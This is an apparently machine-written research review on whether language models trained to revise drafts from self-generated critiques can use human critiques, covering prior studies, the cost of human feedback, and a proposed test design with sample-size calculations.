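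ConvCodeWorld has the equivalent four scores, with the novice mix as the familiar feedback and expert comments as the unfamiliar. When the models revised their own drafts, the penalty for unfamiliar feedback was 4.6 points at the larger size and 5.9 at the smaller. When they revised CodeLlama's stored drafts, the penalty was −0.8 and 0.7 points, respectively.

Older studies replaced human critiques with model-written ones but did not report all four scores. Of these, *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) best isolates the quality of the critiques. Its reviser was GPT-3, which was given a few worked examples in the prompt but no further training. Since GPT-3 had not trained on human critiques for these tasks, such training can't explain a difference between critics.

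In one task, GPT-3 corrected plans for everyday activities. The human critique of one plan, for putting soap in a dishwasher, is that the dispenser has to be open first. In the other task, GPT-3 corrected summaries from Saunders and colleagues' dataset. A much smaller model learned to write critiques, first by imitating people and then through rewards for critiques that led to better revisions. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how many words a revision shares with a reference answer.

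| Critique given to GPT-3 | Plans | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the answer." | 15.8 | 54.3 |
| From the critic trained by imitation | 19.4 | 53.2 |
| From the critic after reward training | 22.1 | 55.1 |
| From a person | 40.7 | 58.3 |

Compared with the general instruction, human critiques raised the score by 24.9 points on plans and 4.0 on summaries, while the best model-written critiques raised it by only 6.3 on plans and 0.8 on summaries. Human critiques of plans often came close to stating the missing step, which helps explain the large gap on plans.

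Bad critiques can also make answers worse. In a third task, GPT-3 sorted words alphabetically and got 63.7% of the lists exactly right. The figure fell to 38.9% after critiques from a critic trained by imitation, which had learned from artificial errors that differed from the ones GPT-3 made. Training the critic with rewards brought the figure up to 66.1%, and accurate critiques written by a program raised it to 75.9%. GPT-3 had not trained on any particular wording of critiques, so unfamiliar wording does not explain the fall, though a developer who saw the same fall in a trained corrector might have blamed it.

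### When the corrector had trained on human critiques

Saunders and colleagues trained their models to revise summaries using only human critiques. They removed the critique from half of the revision examples, so the same models also practised revising without one. At test time, each model received its own critiques.

The model's critiques appeared to help more than direct revision only when the researchers generated several and kept the one the model rated most helpful. This suggests that the quality of the critiques was limiting the revisions. Human judges also found the model's critiques helpful much less often than human ones. Unfamiliar style is a less likely cause because the model had learned to write critiques by imitating the same annotators.

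The main results do not include a score for revisions that used human critiques, so we can't tell from them how much was lost by replacing those critiques. The *RL4F* experiment gives a rough idea because it used the same dataset and found a benefit from human critiques, but its reviser was a different model.

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) tests a method called imitation learning from language feedback. People comment on a model's failed programs, a second model (the refiner) repairs them, and the original model trains on the repaired programs to improve its first attempts. With human comments, the original model solved 36% of a set of basic Python problems at the first attempt, up from 26% before training. When InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote both the comments and the repairs, the original model solved 19% or 25%, depending on how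 many worked examples InstructGPT's prompt contained. This comparison changed both the source of the comments and the refiner.

The human comments were probably better. The researchers found the model's comments were more often wrong or irrelevant and covered fewer bugs. Having InstructGPT comment on up to 200 problems did not close the gap. But the refiner in the human version had trained on 44 examples with human comments, while InstructGPT had only its prompt, so a better refiner may partly explain the better result. The final scores also measure only first attempts, made without feedback.

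Before training, the refiner repaired 13.8% of the problems within ten tries when it had the right comments and 4.0% when it had comments about other programs, so it was using what the comments said. After training on the 44 examples, it repaired 47% with the right comments. The researchers do not report a matching figure for the trained refiner with irrelevant or model-written comments, so the rise could reflect better repair skills as well as better use of comments.

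*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing a trained corrector on both kinds of critique. It introduces DeFacto, a collection of news summaries with human instructions for correcting factual errors. One summary names *Planet Earth II* as the source of a wildlife scene, but the article does not mention it, so the instruction is to remove the name. Annotators wrote their instructions by filling in one of six templates, such as "remove" or "replace".

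The researchers trained an editor, based on the 11-billion-parameter model T0pp, on 701 faulty summaries with human instructions. They then tested it with instructions from people, from a critic trained to imitate those people, and from GPT-4, which was not trained on the collection. The table also includes a separate editor trained without instructions. Overlap measures how many words a revision shares with the human edit, and DAE and QAFactEval are automatic measures of factual accuracy. Higher is better for all three.

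| Source of instructions | Overlap with human edit | DAE | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, separate editor | 77.0 | 0.835 | 2.248 |
| Trained critic | 75.1 | 0.859 | 2.296 |
| GPT-4 | 63.6 | 0.860 | 2.604 |
| People | 88.7 | 0.904 | 2.470 |

The trained critic's instructions improved DAE scores about a third as much as human instructions did, and QAFactEval scores about a fifth as much. The most likely reason is that the critic's instructions were lower in quality. It had learned to write in the annotators' style, but human judges found only 39% of its instructions useful for correcting the errors and another 31% partly useful.

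The overlap scores exaggerate the difference because the human edit follows the human instruction. An editor that receives the same instruction is more likely to match that edit. If the critic suggests replacing a wrong name but the person removed it, a correct revision can still lose points.

GPT-4's instructions are a better test of unfamiliar feedback, because GPT-4 had not learned to imitate the annotators. The editor's summaries were more accurate with GPT-4's instructions than with human ones as measured by QAFactEval. They were less accurate as measured by DAE, but still more accurate than those of the editor without instructions. So a corrector trained on a few hundred human instructions can probably benefit somewhat from a critic it has never encountered.

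Despite that benefit, the summaries' overlap with the human edits fell from 76.0 to 63.6 after the editor followed GPT-4's instructions. Some of this drop may reflect different but equally good corrections. The editor may also have rewritten parts that were already right, which would frustrate a user who wanted only one name removed. Liu and colleagues did not give both human and GPT-4 instructions to an editor without this training, so it is unclear whether the extra changes came from GPT-4's advice or from the editor's difficulty interpreting it.

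## Why are direct tests rare, and what would a good one look like?

A direct test would train a model on its own critiques, then check whether it used human critiques more than before. Such tests are rare because human critiques cost far more than model-written ones, each applies to a single draft, and they are often hardest to score on tasks where only the user knows what is wanted. Cost is a stronger reason not to train on human critiques than not to test with them, because about 63 hours of writing would be enough for a basic comparison.

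### What human comments cost

*MINT* estimated that a comment cost about $0.90 at US wages, based on 96 seconds of writing. The SPLASH annotators, who commented on wrong database queries, took about six minutes per query, including the time to decide whether it was wrong. They worked through 5,409 queries, which comes to about 540 hours. *HelpSteer3* needed more than 7,000 annotators, and its science and coding tasks required people with a relevant degree or work experience.

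In ConvCodeWorld, Han and colleagues spent $215 on 15,905 comments from GPT-4o and estimated that human comments would have cost about $14,792, so the simulated ones cost about 1.5% as much. The estimate is based on the 96 seconds per comment from *MINT* and an assumed average US wage of $35.04 an hour. At SPLASH's six minutes per comment, it would be about $55,700.

Reinforcement learning needs even more comments. Cook and colleagues ran eight conversations of up to four turns on each of 2,000 problems, so one pass through the problems could require 48,000 hints. At 96 seconds each, people would need 1,280 hours to write them. They would also have to write them during training, because each hint responds to a draft the model has just produced.

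A test needs far fewer comments. Sixty-three hours of writing would cost about $2,200 at the same wage, so price alone doesn't explain why tests are rare. According to *MINT*, another reason is that people apply inconsistent standards and their feedback is hard to reproduce. A team can use the same model to comment on every new system but can't easily bring back the same people.

Researchers therefore often use simulated feedback even in tests. *MulFeRL* (2026) trains a model to revise its work over several turns, then uses model-written comments to measure its use of feedback. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how AI research agents revise their reports, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comments on content. People rated 100 pieces of simulated feedback as near-perfect on qualities such as naturalness.

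A simulated user's comment can sound natural and still miss what the real user would have complained about. *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulated user with records of five AI researchers working with coding agents. The simulator was good at deciding when to correct the agent, with an F1 score of 0.906 (1 means no false alarms and no misses). But its comments captured the preference behind the researcher's real correction only 66.8% of the time.

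### Critiques go stale

A comment such as "Address is wrong" is useless if the next model chooses the right column, so comments can quickly become outdated. Those in SPLASH describe mistakes by Seq2Struct, which was among the best parsers available in June 2019, but a successor had set a new record by April 2020. Elgohary and colleagues also collected comments on 179 mistakes by another parser, EditSQL. Their corrector, which had fixed about a quarter of Seq2Struct's errors, fixed only 14.6% of these. Yan and colleagues cite this dependence on one parser as a reason to simulate feedback instead.

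Old drafts can also become too easy to correct, because a strong model may solve the problem from scratch whatever the comment says. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students who held misconceptions and found that the stronger models usually corrected themselves even after irrelevant feedback, apparently because they had solved the problem again. A useful test therefore needs drafts that current models still get wrong on a retry, with new comments on those drafts.

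Live conversations are even harder to reuse. *PersonaForge* (2026) analysed logs of people working with AI agents and found that users pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. About 36% of the corrections came after the agent had used a tool, such as running a command. Users were reacting to the files and results the agent had produced. Another model would have produced different ones, so the same correction might not make sense in its session.

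### Finding critics and scoring revisions

Programs can score maths and code, but few people can find the error when a strong model gets a hard problem wrong. Even checking a correction can be difficult. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked annotators whether revisions had fixed planted errors, the annotators marked 16 of the 110 cases as too unfamiliar to judge.

Almost anyone can say that an email sounds too formal, but no program can confirm that the revision has the tone they wanted. A model could judge the revision instead, though model judges sometimes rate the uncorrected version higher.

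One solution is to give each participant a private requirement that a program can check. For example, a participant might be told that a product summary must be under 60 words and mention the price. After reading a long draft, they might write "way too long, and how much is it?" A program would then check the model's revision for length and price. The participant is still acting out an instruction, but the test would cover information the model can't work out for itself.

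### Five models and one set of drafts

The test could begin with a base model's wrong answers to programming problems, database questions and tasks with private requirements. People would comment on each answer without seeing the correct one or knowing which models the researchers planned to compare. Every model would then revise the same answers using the same comments.

This design keeps the critiques fixed and changes the editing model. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead changes the model that selects and criticises the answers, while keeping the pool of answers and two editing models fixed.

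The researchers would compare the base model with four trained versions of it.

| Model | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Provides the starting point |
| Self-trained | Revises drafts after reading its own critiques | Tests transfer from self-generated feedback |
| Teacher-trained | Revises drafts after reading critiques from a teacher with the answers | Shows whether outside information in training helps |
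| Human-trained | Revises drafts after reading human critiques | Shows how much improvement is realistic |
| Control | Revises drafts after the same fixed message every time | Measures the effect of practice at revising |

The control could follow *DRIFT* (2026), in which several of the compared methods train a model to revise wrong answers after a short, generic message that says the answer is wrong.

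The four trained models should get the same problems, drafts, reward and amount of training. Otherwise the self-trained model might do better only because it had practised more. If its use of human critiques improves no more than the control's, reading its own critiques has not helped beyond the practice itself. If the teacher-trained model improves and the self-trained one doesn't, that would support the argument that self-critiques fail because they contain no new information.

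Using the same training drafts for every model has a drawback. Methods such as PAG normally have a model criticise its latest answers as it improves, but here it would practise on answers the base model wrote before training. The researchers could test whether this matters by adding a sixth model trained in the usual way.

The human-trained model would be the most expensive part. Two thousand training comments at six minutes each would take 200 hours, more than three times as long as the comments for the basic test. A team with little money could still measure transfer without this model, but it would not know how much improvement to expect from the best available training data.

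### Seven kinds of feedback

Each model would revise each draft under seven conditions. The invented examples below use the earlier draft that gave the length of a train journey as 4 hours 30 minutes instead of 3 hours 30 minutes.

| Feedback | Example | What the condition helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | "This answer is wrong. Try again." | A gain that comes from retrying |
| Self-written | "Check the subtraction." | A failure to learn even from the model's own kind of critique |
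| Teacher's | "The minutes are right, but count the hours again." | An inability to use even well-informed critiques |
| Human | "nope, an hour too long" | A gain limited to model-written critiques |
| Human, rewritten | "The answer is incorrect. The stated time is one hour too long." | Unfamiliar style as the cause of a poor revision |
| Mismatched | "you forgot to convert to euros" | A gain that any comment would produce |
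| Deliberately wrong | "nope, an hour too short" | Obedience that looks like good use of feedback |

In the condition without a critique, the model is still told that its answer is wrong, because a human critique would also reveal that. Uptake then measures only what the rest of the critique adds.

The rewritten condition keeps a person's point but puts it in the style of a synthetic critique. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) similarly used a program to turn experts' comments into bullet points and remove references to particular models before another model used them. In the proposed test, the rewriter must not see the answer, and a person should check that it has added nothing, as it would if it changed "That can't be right" to "The subtraction is wrong".

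Suppose the self-trained model scores 60% with the original human comments and 66% with the rewritten ones, while the base model scores 55% with both. Then the unfamiliar style of the original comments probably lowers the self-trained model's score by about six points. If rewriting makes no difference but the teacher's critiques raise the score to 75%, the problem is more likely to be information missing from the human comments.

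The mismatched comments matter most for strong models, which may solve the problem again after any criticism. If a model gains 12 points from the right comments and 11 from comments about other drafts, it has made almost no use of what people wrote. But a mismatched comment can mislead a model and lower its score, which would make the right comments look more useful than they are. Comparing the score with mismatched comments to the score with no critique shows whether that has happened.

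The researchers should include some correct drafts among those that receive deliberately wrong comments. They could then count how often each model abandons a correct answer because of the comment.

Testing five models with seven kinds of feedback on 625 drafts would produce 21,875 revisions, but people would have to write only one ordinary comment per draft and a smaller number of deliberately wrong ones.

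### How many drafts the test needs

Suppose that two models score 47.5% and 52.5% when they revise with human critiques, a difference of 5 points. A common standard for a test is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 0.842 and 1.960, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

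If each model revises its own separate set of drafts, the number needed per model is

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / δ²

where p1 and p2 are the two scores and δ is the difference between them. With scores near 50%, this is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570. Each model would therefore need roughly 1,600 drafts. Five models would need almost 8,000, which would take people about 785 hours to comment on.

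Using the same drafts for every model is much more efficient. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, an item that both models get right or both get wrong doesn't help show which model is better. Only the disagreements count. If d is the share of drafts that one model fixes and the other doesn't, the number needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

| Drafts on which the models disagree | Drafts needed | Hours of writing at six minutes each |
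|---|---|---|
| 10% | 314 | 31 |
| 20% | 628 | 63 |
| 30% | 942 | 94 |
| 50% | 1,570 | 157 |

If only one of two models fixes the draft in 20% of cases, about 625 drafts are enough to detect a 5-point difference between them. The models would disagree on about 125 of those drafts, with the better model fixing about 78 and the other fixing the remaining 47. The same 625 drafts and comments could be used to test all five models.

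The 20% is an assumption. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a similar example with models scoring 65% and 60%. That test needs 1,028 items, and the models would disagree on about 33% of them. Two versions of the same base model should agree more often than unrelated models, but randomness in their wording will add some disagreement. A pilot with 100 drafts would give a rough estimate of the disagreement rate.

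Kotawala also warns that sample-size calculators make it easy to plan too small a test. With three of the five tools and formulas compared, a natural-looking adjustment for shared items gives a sample size of 515 instead of 1,028.

Small test sets can reliably detect only large improvements, a problem that *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examines across language research. The experiment by Yan and colleagues used 284 EditSQL errors. If two models' results differed on 20% of them, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect would be about 7.4 points, roughly twice the gain they found from simulated comments.

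Testing several models raises the number of drafts needed, because each extra comparison makes a false positive more likely. If the researchers compare all four trained models with the base model and split the 5% false-positive risk among the comparisons, they need about 890 drafts. They can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison in advance.

Related drafts also carry less information than unrelated ones. MMLU-Pro, a large test of knowledge and reasoning, could not reliably separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten. That number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for similarities between questions on the same subject. The researchers should therefore use only one draft per problem and spread the problems across many topics.

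### Why changes in uptake need more drafts

The calculation so far compares final scores, but transfer is a change in uptake, which depends on four scores. For each draft, let H be 1 if the model fixes it with the human critique and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for a retry without a critique. The change in uptake on that draft is

D = (H_trained − N_trained) − (H_base − N_base)

Chance affects all four results. The variance of D, which measures how much it varies from draft to draft, is

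Var(D) = Var(H_trained − H_base) + Var(N_trained − N_base) − 2 × Cov(H_trained − H_base, N_trained − N_base)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the trained model tends to improve on the same drafts with and without a critique. If the models disagree on 20% of drafts in each condition and the two sets of disagreements are unrelated, the covariance is zero, the variance is about 0.40 instead of 0.20, and the test needs about 1,256 drafts, or 126 hours of writing. If the disagreements have a correlation of 0.5, the number needed falls back to about 628 drafts. A cautious team would plan for 1,256.

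Each model could also revise every draft several times, which requires more computing but no extra human writing. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeated sampling reduces the noise from a model's random choice of words, but a small set of drafts may still be unrepresentative.

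### A live round

The base model wrote the frozen drafts, so they may not contain the mistakes that a trained model would make and its users would comment on.

Han and colleagues found that models ranked in a similar order on frozen and live versions of their test, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. But GPT-4o wrote the comments, and the models varied widely in ability. Two versions of the same base model would be much closer in ability, so a small change in conditions could reverse their order.

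In a live round, people would work with a randomly assigned model, without knowing which one, and comment on its drafts for a few turns. The model would also revise each draft without the comment, hidden from the user, to provide a retry score. Afterwards, the researchers could have the other models revise the first draft from each session using the same comment.

Each model would have its own sessions, so the calculation for separate drafts applies. With 200 sessions per model and success rates near 50%, the live round could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. It could reveal a large difference that the frozen test had missed, but it could not confirm a 5-point gain.

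### Human critiques that already exist

Several public collections could reduce the amount of new writing.

| Collection | Contents | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| SPLASH, from Elgohary and colleagues | 9,314 comments on 3,548 different wrong queries, with correct queries | Mistakes from a 2019 parser; ten original commenters; very short comments, some of them paraphrases |
| HelpSteer3, from Wang and colleagues | Comments on 81,642 answers, with edited versions of 14,461 | Answers from models of 2024 or earlier; a fixed opening phrase; comments only in English; no answer key |
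| Real complaints, from Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Users' complaints from logged conversations | English only; personal preferences filtered out; no reliable score for revisions |

Other collections have only part of what the test needs. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains critiques of philosophical and other conceptual positions, rated for quality, but no revisions to score. Its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and readers can often tell that a model wrote them. Comparing human and model-written critiques could therefore confuse quality with style, which is another reason to include rewritten human comments.

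The IteraTeR dataset contains 172,692 human edits to texts such as Wikipedia articles. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to teach a model what human edits look like. The edits have labels such as "fluency" and "clarity", but no human comments requesting them. A model could write a comment for each edit, but those comments would be synthetic.

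SPLASH is the best choice for a cheap first test because a program can check the revised queries. A team that had not trained on it could use all 3,548 wrong queries, more than enough to detect a 5-point change in uptake under the assumptions above. The team would need only a base model and a self-trained version. Each model would revise the queries with no comment, with the right comment, and with a comment about another query. Nobody would have to write anything new.

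The models may have seen SPLASH in their original training, because it has been public since 2020. Strong models may also fix most of these old mistakes on a retry, leaving little for the comments to improve. The retry score would show whether this happened. A small open model, like many used in self-correction research, would be more likely to leave enough mistakes to study.
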